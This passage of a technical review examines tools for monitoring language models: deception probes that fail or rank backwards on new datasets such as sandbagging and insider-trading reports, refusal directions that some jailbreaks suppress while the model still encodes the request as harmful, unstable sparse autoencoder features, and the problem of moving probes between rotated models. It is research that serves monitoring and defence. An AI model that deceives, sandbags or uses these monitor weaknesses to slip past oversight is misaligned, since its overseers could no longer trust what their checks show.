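Every probe is almost perfect on its own dataset, but most score near or below chance on the others. Transfer was better in the 4B model, where the role-play probe scored 0.87 and 0.85 on the other two datasets. Each probe used the layer that was best for its training data, which might be the wrong layer for the test data. Kumar reports that changing the layer didn't help. But that check is hard to rely on, because its average AUROC for the 27B model was 0.60 before any change, while the six transfer results in the table average 0.42.

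It is also unclear whether these probes detect deception at all. In 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" answers to factual questions, the model gave the right answer despite being instructed to deceive. In the two models where Kumar compared them, the probe detected these cases as well as the successful lies. It seems to respond to the instruction to deceive, which fits Natarajan and colleagues' finding that the instruction pair matters most. Such a probe could flag a model that is under deceptive instructions, but it would not identify which answers are false.

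### When a probe ranks backwards

Several values in the table are well below 0.5, the score for guessing. An AUROC of 0.15 means that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores above a randomly chosen honest one only 15% of the time, so the probe separates the two classes fairly well but in the wrong order. Reversing its sign would raise the AUROC to 0.85, but an operator needs labelled examples from the new dataset to know that the sign is wrong.

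An informal test posted on an online forum found the same effect in five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes trained on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging. This is weak evidence about how probes perform on a model's own deception, because the models were small and processed replies written by a 70B model. The datasets also differed in format, since the role-play data was free dialogue and the sandbagging data was multiple choice.

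That difference in format could reverse a probe's ranking of deceptive and honest replies. Suppose the first coordinate of the activation tracks deception and the second tracks a theatrical tone. In the role-play data, deceptive replies average (1, 2) and honest ones (0, 0), so a probe that uses the difference in means has the direction (1, 2). In the new data, deceptive replies average (1, 0) and honest ones (0, 1). The probe gives the deceptive replies an average score of 1 and the honest ones 2. A probe that ignored the second coordinate would score deceptive replies higher on average in both datasets.

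*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) looked for such a restriction in Llama 3.1 8B. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-play and tested it on sandbagging and on two insider-trading datasets, in which a model either reports its trades to a manager or answers a direct question about them. The ordinary probe scored 0.606 on sandbagging. The forum test got 0.157 with the same model and pair of datasets, but it used a layer about a quarter of the way up, while Yoo and Skapars used one near the middle. So the reversal is not a fixed property of how the model represents deception.

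Yoo and Skapars selected components for their probe from the 100 leading principal components of the role-play activations. They started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC on the target dataset, while fitting the probe's weights only on role-play. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average.

| Probe trained on role-play | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
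|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |

(The third dataset leaves little to improve, because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on it.)

The second row is an upper limit, because the search used labels that an operator would not have for a new kind of deception. For the third row, a language model read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component and rated how likely the contrast was to hold elsewhere. The 19 components with the top rating closed 78% of the gap on insider-trading reports and 25% on sandbagging, without any target data. Choosing the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily gave no improvement. The features that work best on the training data seem to be specific to it.

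A probe fitted to 15 components is still a single direction in the full space. For each target, then, role-play data can yield one direction that works, although the usual fitting procedure doesn't find it. This result doesn't show that deception needs several directions at once. We also don't know whether one direction could work for all the targets, since the search chose different components for each and only five appeared in more than one selection. The study covers one model and one training dataset.

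### Refusal as the case for a single direction

The best-known evidence for a single direction concerns refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) recount in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction whose removal from the residual stream makes models refuse fewer harmful requests. Adding the direction makes them refuse harmless requests, so the evidence is causal.

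One direction can be enough to control refusal, but other directions have the same effect. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of all mixtures of a few perpendicular directions, with no negative amounts. The cones had up to five dimensions in every model tested.

Joad and colleagues computed a separate mean-difference direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from harmful requests to questions with missing information. The directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other (angles of 53° to 66°). Steering along any of them still had much the same effect on how often the model refused, including on harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for instance whether it cited a policy or asked for clarification. Removing the direction for safety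 refusals left many of the other kinds in place, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 suppressed refusal more broadly.

A single direction therefore works well for controlling refusal in general, but it reveals little about the different kinds of refusal. It is also a poor substitute for a harmfulness probe, because a model can encode harmfulness separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites evidence that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) suppress refusal even though the model's activations still encode the request as harmful. A monitor that reads only the refusal direction could miss those requests.

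### What extra dimensions cost

A subspace is worth fitting when the concept has more than two values, or when a second property reverses the signal. Natarajan and colleagues mention earlier lie detectors that misclassified negated versions of the statements they were trained on. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a probe designed for this problem. It reduces each activation to two coordinates, one for truth and one for whether the statement is affirmed or negated. Fitting it requires labelled examples of both affirmed and negated statements.

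Finding a subspace also makes overfitting easier. Engels and colleagues had only 49 weekday prompts, and each Mistral 7B activation has 4,096 coordinates. With that many coordinates, a linear map could place the 49 activations almost anywhere on a circle, even if the model doesn't arrange them that way. They therefore reduced each activation to five principal components before fitting the map.

A nonlinear probe helps when no weighted sum can separate the classes, as with "Tuesday or Friday", but it needs far more weights. On Gemma 3 27B, Kumar's linear probe had about 5,400 weights and the neural network about 1.4 million, each trained on 1,200 examples. The network did no better because the linear probe's score was already near the maximum. A nonlinear probe is also unlikely to fix poor transfer, since a more flexible probe can more easily fit peculiarities of the training set.

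Using several probes makes sense when an operator knows which kinds of deception matter and has examples of each, but it raises more false alarms. If five probes each flag 1% of harmless replies and their errors are independent, together they flag 4.9%. To keep the total near 1%, each probe needs a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. At that rate, only about two of 1,000 harmless examples would score above a probe's threshold, which is too few to set it precisely.

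More varied training data is sometimes a simpler fix than more dimensions. When Kumar told Gemma 3 27B to answer like a pirate, a poet or one of six other characters, the deception probe's mean AUROC fell to 0.485. In a second experiment, a probe trained on four of the eight styles scored 0.983 on the other four. Most of that improvement came from reading a different layer, where a probe trained without any styles already scored 0.921.

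## Are sparse autoencoder features the model's own units?

The quality of a deception probe depends heavily on the prompts its builder chose. An SAE needs no such prompts, so its features might seem more likely to be the units the model itself computes with. If they are, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features, even if they start from different random seeds (which determine an SAE's initial weights).

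### Two runs on the same activations

Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in the other. To match them, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other to maximize the total cosine similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 first, because they are the closest, would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

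Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm separately on the directions that the features detect and the directions that they write. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, each time with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia 160M shared 42% of them, while two with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one run's dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many runs were added.

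Some of the unmatched features are easy to explain. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only this description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where the feature was active. The feature's partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and seemed to detect fragments of words. So a single run can miss features that people would find meaningful.

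Agreement depends on how the SAE is built and trained. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even with about the same number of active features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs with a sparsity penalty on GPT-2 and found that 94% of features had a close match in another SAE of the same size. It compared only the writing directions, which is an easier test. The 30% for Llama therefore applies to one model, one SAE design and one matching rule, and a different design might give a much higher figure.

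### How often a feature reappears

Comparing two runs can't tell us whether an unmatched feature is a fluke or one that most other runs would find. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 were active per token. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a feature whose writing direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it:

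reappearance probability = runs with a match / 95

A feature with a match in 76 runs has a reappearance probability of 0.8. Matches at this threshold are very unlikely to occur by chance. A random direction in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the closest of 16,384 other random directions.

The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, so a second run should contain about 75% of the first run's features, compared with 42% for Pythia. The figure is probably higher in part because the dictionaries were half the size and the rule ignored the directions that features detect. Most features either almost always or almost never reappeared. About 52% were stable, which Gerasimov and colleagues define as a reappearance probability of at least 0.95, and about 10% were unstable, with a probability of at most 0.05.

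To find out which features matter to GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstructions and left out some of the features. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so to make the comparison fair, they removed four unstable features for every stable one. The unstable group was then active more often in total (4 × 0.18% = 0.72%, against 0.44%), but removing it still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions than removing the stable group.

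Stable and unstable features also differ in content. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically written explanations of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature was active on words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one on the phrase "no longer". Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

So the features that contribute most to the model's performance on ordinary text also tend to reappear. This is reassuring, but it is an average over ordinary text, and a monitor may be meant to detect something that almost never occurs there. A feature for it could be important to the operator but barely affect the average loss.

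Stability also has a cost. These are some of the SAE types that Gerasimov and colleagues compared, where explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
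| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable, but it leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for the TopK SAE with a similar number of active features. More training doesn't eliminate the instability either. In the TopK setup, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Pooling features from several runs works better. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief tuning, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Some features became less reproducible during tuning, so features that rarely reappear may still be useful for reconstruction.

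### Different features in the same plane

A feature from one SAE can fail to reappear in another even if both have captured the same part of the activation. Suppose each SAE has three features in the same plane, the first at 0°, 120° and 240°, and the second at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each feature is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other dictionary, so its highest cosine similarity is 0.5. If a match requires at least 0.7, no feature in either dictionary has a match in the other.

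Yet either one can rebuild every point in the plane. Take the point at 30° with length 1, whose coordinates are (0.87, 0.50):

first SAE: 1.15 × (feature at 0°) + 0.58 × (feature at 120°)

second SAE: 1.15 × (feature at 60°) + 0.58 × (feature at 300°)

Each dictionary reconstructs this point exactly, using two features whose unit values add up to 1.73, so the training loss for the point is the same. If the activations are spread evenly around the circle, the average losses are also equal, because rotating the first dictionary by 60° produces the second. The random seed then determines which one training finds.

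The two SAEs are no longer tied if the activations cluster in particular directions. For a point at exactly 0°, the first SAE needs one feature with value 1, while the second needs two with value 1 each. If most texts produce points near 0°, 120° and 240°, the sparsity penalty is lower for the first dictionary, and repeated training runs should find it. An SAE can therefore identify individual features when the activations cluster this way, but otherwise it may identify only the plane.

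This ambiguity matters less for a linear probe. A probe that reads the first coordinate gives the point at 30° a score of 0.87 whichever SAE rebuilt it. But a monitor that uses the first SAE's feature at 0° depends on that SAE, because the second has no equivalent feature.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the same thing in GPT-2. The unstable features' writing directions had an effective rank (roughly the number of dimensions they fill) of 59 to 65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for stable features. The main directions of the unstable set in one run also captured the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as those runs' own main directions did. But the unstable directions still fill about 450 to 500 dimensions, so they are much less restricted than directions confined to a plane.

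Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered a similar subspace from run to run. A shared subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, but the researchers don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

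### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

Even if every run found the same features, those features might depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features between them. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched features to the smallest SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so it had been missing information that the larger one captured.

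Larger SAEs also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine, one for each combination, so that only "blue square" is active. The larger SAE activates fewer features, which the training loss rewards even if the network handles colour and shape separately. Two training runs could therefore learn the same features even if those features are not the network's own.

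Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the writing directions of a first one, which had 49,152 features. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts related to scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini, given only descriptions of a feature's parts, picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the writing directions, so the parts only partly account for a typical feature.

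### Plausible explanations are weak evidence

The usual argument for SAE features is that people can understand them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this argument by training SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, so that the models retained nothing they had learned. They had a language model explain 100 features per SAE and scored each explanation by how well it predicted which tokens activated the feature.

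In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, although the gap was larger in the smallest models. This is possible because a random network still gives the word "Monday" a consistent starting vector and transforms it in a consistent way, so an SAE can find a "Monday" feature that is easy to explain. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance.

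The features do differ in how abstract they are. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random networks they mostly still responded to one or a few. Trained and random networks also differ in how stable their features are. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, few features reappeared between runs, although many still had convincing explanations.

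Other common tests of SAE quality have a similar weakness. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with versions in which either the detecting or the writing directions stayed at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions came close on every test:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Restricted baseline |
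|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying texts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of these baselines was only partly random, because each writing direction could turn up to 37° from its starting point. A direction that started at right angles to a feature could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. If two units with unrelated starting points both turned as far as they could toward the same feature, their cosine with each other would be only about 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). So two SAEs could both do well on these tests and still share few features under the 0.7 rule.

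Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE types on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three, including JumpReLU, recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. On GPT-2, however, JumpReLU was more stable than TopK. The comparison is loose because one result comes from artificial data and the other from a real model. Still, it is a reason not to treat stability as proof that the features are correct, since an SAE might miss the same rare features every time.

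### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's features can miss a concept that a probe detects easily. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100, summed over all coordinates, and half of the texts are harmful. The means of the harmful and harmless texts differ by 4 units along one direction, and the variance within each class along that direction is 1. The difference between the classes adds 4 to the variance along the direction, so it accounts for 5 of the 100. A probe along it would have an AUROC of Φ(4/√2), or about 0.998. An SAE that explained 89% of the variance could omit this direction entirely, because it would leave 11 units unexplained and the direction accounts for only 5.

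Larger dictionaries reduce the error slowly. In Leask and colleagues' SAEs, a 128-fold increase in features, from 768 to 98,304, lowered the mean squared error from 2.72 to 1.14.

A small reconstruction error can also affect the model's predictions more than its size suggests. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced GPT-2's activations at one layer with the output of a standard SAE that had about 69 active features per token. The next-token loss rose from 3.139 to 3.284, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 13%. They also describe earlier work in which much of the causal effect of some features passed through the reconstruction error rather than the SAE's features.

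Braun and colleagues then trained SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. Such an SAE raised the loss about as much as a standard SAE with only 27.5 active features, although it reconstructed the activations much less accurately. Standard SAEs therefore use part of their capacity to represent variation that hardly affects the output. Braun and colleagues report that the features from output-trained SAEs were not robust across seeds either.

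### SAE features against plain probes

To be useful for monitoring, SAE features only have to classify better than a plain probe or need fewer labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with plain probes on 113 binary classification datasets, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes.

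They tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods would improve results. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no average improvement when examples were few or one class was rare. Compared directly with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when labels were wrong and often did worse on altered texts.

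A feature can be narrower than its name suggests. One feature that seemed to detect the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

Some earlier work had found that SAE probes did better than plain ones. Kantamneni and colleagues trace part of the difference to how the probes combine tokens:

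| SAE probe reads | Plain probe reads | Datasets where the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Each feature's highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| The better of the two | Last token or a learned weighting of all tokens | 8.7% |

Much of the SAE's apparent advantage in the second row came from using the whole text. The advantage shrank by more than half when the plain probe could use the whole text too.

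The best evidence on the other side is from Tillman and Mossing, who tested probes for harassment, violence, wrong answers and sentiment on GPT-4o. SAE probes that took each feature's highest value over the text outperformed probes on raw activations. GPT-4o is larger than the models tested earlier, so the earlier negative results may not apply to it. However, the plain probes they describe read either the last token or the highest value of each coordinate. They don't describe a probe that learns how to weight tokens, which was the baseline that removed much of the SAE advantage on Gemma. When more compute is available, they recommend a plain probe on activations from a prompt that asks the model about the category.

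SAE features may still help people find problems in a dataset. In a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature's predictions often differed from the labels, and a panel of three language models classified about 25% of the labels as wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, that feature was more accurate than logistic regression, perhaps because a probe with thousands of weights can also fit the labelling errors. But Kantamneni and colleagues could have found the bad labels with logistic regression alone.

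### The baseline for comparing two models

Two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds learn partly different features, so unmatched features alone don't show that two models differ. At a mean reappearance probability of 0.75, about 4,100 of 16,384 GPT-2 features would have no match in a second SAE trained on GPT-2. At the 30% rate for Llama 3 8B, about 92,000 of 131,000 features would have no match. A study that finds unmatched features between two models therefore also needs to report how many it finds between two SAEs on the same model, using the same SAE design and matching rule.

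The SAEs in this control must start from different seeds. If training changes many directions only slightly, two SAEs with the same starting weights will look alike even when they are trained on different activations. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this contributed to an earlier finding that features match well between neighbouring layers.

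Stable features allow a stricter test. If runs are independent, a feature with a reappearance probability of 0.95 would be missing from all three new runs on its own model only 0.0125% of the time (0.05³). We would therefore expect at most about one such feature among GPT-2's roughly 8,500 stable features. If many stable features were missing from all three runs on another model, chance differences between seeds would be unlikely to explain it, but the rule for matching features across the two models could still be the cause.

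## Why can a direction from one model not be used as it stands in another?

Each weight of a linear probe multiplies one coordinate of the activation, so the probe works only if each coordinate represents what it did when the probe was trained. A second model may arrange its activations differently, even if it gives exactly the same answers. For example, rotating the first model's activations and adjusting its weights to compensate can leave every answer unchanged but require a completely different probe.

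### The same model in rotated coordinates

An orthogonal matrix Q rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, so QᵀQ = I. Suppose we want a copy of a model in which every activation h becomes Qh. We change the weights as follows:

- each token's embedding e becomes Qe
- each matrix W that reads from the residual stream becomes WQᵀ
- each matrix V that writes to the residual stream becomes QV
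- the output matrix U, which turns the last activation into a score for every possible next token, becomes UQᵀ

A layer that used to compute Wh now computes WQᵀQh, which equals Wh, so its attention and its neural network receive the same numbers as before. The layer now writes Qo where it used to write o. Since Qh + Qo = Q(h + o), the residual stream stays rotated through every layer. The output matrix computes UQᵀQh = Uh, so the next-token probabilities are unchanged for every text. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this for transformers with a suitable kind of normalisation.

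The old probe fails because nobody rotated it. Take two coordinates and let Q turn every vector by 90°, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x):

| | Harmful text | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Score from the probe (1, 0) | 2 | −2 |
| Rotated activation | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Score from the old probe (1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Score from the rotated probe (0, 1) | 2 | −2 |

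The old probe now gives both texts the same score, but the model works as before. A later layer that applied the weights (1, 3) to the harmful text's activations got 2 + 3 = 5, and with the rotated weights (−3, 1) it still gets 3 + 2 = 5.

If a real model's activations are rotated at random, the correct probe for the rotated activations points in a random direction. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 1/64 for an activation with 4,096 coordinates. Suppose the original probe's AUROC was 0.998, with the class averages four standard deviations apart, and the activations vary equally in all directions within each class. Along the old probe's direction, the rotated class averages would be only 4/64, or about 0.06, standard deviations apart, and the probe's AUROC would be about 0.52 or 0.48, depending on the sign of the cosine.

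So however closely two models agree in their outputs, that agreement can't show that a raw direction will carry over. (This also applies to distillation, where a student model learns to reproduce another model's outputs.)

Engineers already rotate models to compress them. Ashkboos and colleagues line up a model's coordinates with the principal components of its activations, then delete the least important coordinates. This removed 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models before storing their numbers in four bits. An operator who compresses a model this way knows the rotation Q and can apply it to the probe as well.

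### What normalisation allows

Transformers rescale the activation before each layer uses it, and the proof has to allow for this. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the activation by its length, up to a constant. Rotation doesn't change the length, so the model can normalise and rotate in either order. Many versions also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, which makes the order matter. Absorbing these scales into the next weight matrix solves this problem.

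An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each of them. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). For example, subtracting the average turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), and the 90° rotation then gives (1, 1). Rotating first gives (−1, 3), and subtracting the average then gives (−2, 2). Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the subtraction into the matrices that write to the residual stream, which produces an equivalent RMSNorm network that they can rotate freely.

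Without normalisation, any invertible matrix would work in place of Q, including one that stretches some directions more than others. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) explains that normalisation narrows the choice to orthogonal matrices. That still leaves a wide choice, since a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million independent angles.

### Preferred coordinates

Some coordinates stand out in a trained model, which we would not expect if the coordinates were completely arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, ruled out normalisation and rounding as causes and tentatively attributed this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Adam scales the update to each weight by that weight's recent gradients, so its results depend on the choice of coordinates.

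A forum post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, describes a thought experiment in which we rotate a network's parameters, train it and undo the rotation. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measures the effect on small matrix-fitting problems. Random rotations changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size and left gradient descent's solution the same to within rounding error.

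Two models trained with Adam can still end up using different coordinates, because Adam treats all coordinates alike, and swapping them or flipping their signs doesn't affect it. The 90° rotation in the example is such a change, since it swaps the two coordinates and flips one sign. A second training run could therefore store in coordinate 900, with the opposite sign, what the first run stored in coordinate 12.

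The most prominent coordinates may also carry little information about the text. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes coordinates with extremely large values that seem to be the same whatever the input, and suggests that they are an artefact of the optimiser.

### Width, depth, tokenizers and training data

Two models from different developers usually differ in more than their coordinates. The most obvious obstacle is width, which can stop the old probe from running. But models of different widths can still compute the same function. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), Q can be a tall matrix whose columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. Such a Q turns a narrow model into a wider one with the same function. If w is the narrow model's probe, Qw is the right probe for the wider model.

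Activations also differ in scale between models. In the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, their typical length was about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. A probe moved from one model to another would therefore need a new threshold, even if it pointed in the right direction.

When two models have different numbers of layers, there is also no obvious way to pair their layers. Sadeghi and Becker chose layers at about the same relative depth, which was layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. Chen and colleagues picked a layer in one model and searched the other for the layer whose activations correlated best with it. They matched layer 6 of GPT-2 Small with layer 10 of GPT-2 Medium.

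Fitting a map between two models requires pairs of corresponding activations. If one tokenizer splits a word into two pieces and the other into three, the tokens don't pair up one to one. Sadeghi and Becker avoid this problem by using only the last token of each text. That is enough for a concept that describes the whole text, but not for an SAE feature that is active on one word fragment.

Because of differences in training data, one model can represent a distinction that another lacks entirely. For example, a model that has seen almost no legal documents may not distinguish two kinds of contract, in which case a probe can't detect the distinction in its activations.

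Much of the difference between models in the same family may be in their coordinate systems. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) took 20,000 tokens from models with a shared tokenizer and computed the cosine between every pair of token vectors in each model. Rotation doesn't affect these cosines, so they could compare models of different widths without fitting a map. The cosines correlated strongly between most models of the same family, but less so between the Gemma 2 models. In Llama 3 models that use separate vectors for input and output tokens, only the output vectors matched well.

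### What identifiability theorems guarantee

The rotation argument shows that identical outputs don't fix a model's coordinates. They do fix something, however. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that under certain conditions, two models with identical outputs have final activations that are related by a linear map. (A quantity is identifiable if the model's output probabilities are enough to determine it, here up to a linear map.)

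Let f(x) be the activation that the output layer receives for text x, and g(y) the output layer's vector for token y. The model computes

P(y given x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / (the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all tokens y′)

Suppose models A and B give the same probabilities for every text. Dividing the probability of token y by that of a reference token y₀ cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

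f_A(x)·(g_A(y) − g_A(y₀)) = f_B(x)·(g_B(y) − g_B(y₀))

If the activations have d coordinates, we write this equation for d different tokens and stack the difference vectors as the rows of two square matrices, L_A and L_B:

L_A f_A(x) = L_B f_B(x)

If both matrices are invertible, then

f_B(x) = L_B⁻¹L_A f_A(x)

The matrix L_B⁻¹L_A doesn't depend on x, so a single linear map works for every text. For L_A and L_B to be invertible, there must be at least d + 1 tokens whose vectors are varied enough. A language model like GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer coordinates, easily meets this condition.

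The theorem covers only the final activation, but many monitors use activations from a layer near the middle of the network. Two models can compute the same final activation in different ways, much as the "clock" and "pizza" networks solve the same addition problems differently.

It also requires identical outputs, which independently trained models never have. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove with counterexamples in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly identical outputs are not enough. In a small example along the same lines, a model has two coordinates and four tokens (red, green, blue and grey) whose output vectors have length 10 and point to 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The activation for each text has length 1 and points toward the correct next token. A second model is the same except that green and blue are swapped.

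Both models give the correct token a probability of 99.99%, so their outputs are almost the same. Yet no linear or affine map turns one model's activations into the other's. In the first model, red and blue have the same midpoint as green and grey. An affine map would keep the two midpoints equal, but in the second model they differ.

The example depends on the models being almost certain of the next token, which language models often are not. Nielsen and colleagues found large differences of this sort between image classifiers that performed about equally well. They also prove that models have similar representations if their outputs are similar under a stricter measure, which uses log-probabilities and so gives weight to unlikely tokens. The evidence for language models is more encouraging. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) reports that independently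 trained GPT-type models with the same architecture and data were close to linearly related.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, extend the theorem to models of different widths. They also drop the condition about varied token vectors, but then the guarantee covers only the part of the final activation that affects the output probabilities. The rest can differ arbitrarily between the models. A probe that reads information the model doesn't use for its output is therefore not guaranteed to have a counterpart in the other model, even if the two models' outputs are identical.

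### Two rules for carrying a direction across

Suppose researchers have fitted one affine map in each direction between models A and B, using activations on the same texts:

h_B ≈ M h_A + m

h_A ≈ N h_B + n

A steering direction v is a change to the activation. To carry it from A to B, we map A's activation with and without the change and take the difference:

(M(h_A + αv) + m) − (M h_A + m) = αMv

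The steering direction for B is therefore Mv, and the constant m cancels.

A probe has to score B's activations, so we translate them back into A's coordinates and apply the old weights there:

w·h_A + b ≈ w·(N h_B + n) + b = (Nᵀw)·h_B + (w·n + b)

The probe for B has weights Nᵀw and constant w·n + b. Leaving out the new constant would change how often the monitor raises an alarm, but not the AUROC.

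An SAE feature needs both rules. Chen and colleagues carry its detecting direction like a probe and its writing direction like a steering vector.

Converting a probe with the steering rule can change the sign of its score. Suppose B stretches the first coordinate by 3, so that (x, y) in A becomes (3x, y) in B. In A, the probe (1, 1) gives the activation (1, −2) a score of 1 − 2 = −1. In B, that activation is (3, −2). The probe rule converts the probe to (1/3, 1), which gives the same score as in A, 1 − 2 = −1. The steering rule converts it to (3, 1), which gives a score of 9 − 2 = 7.

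When N exactly undoes M, the rules give the same vector for every direction only if M = (M⁻¹)ᵀ, or equivalently MᵀM = I, so M must be orthogonal. If the vector's length doesn't matter, M may also stretch all directions equally. Qw was the right probe in the rotated model because Q is orthogonal.

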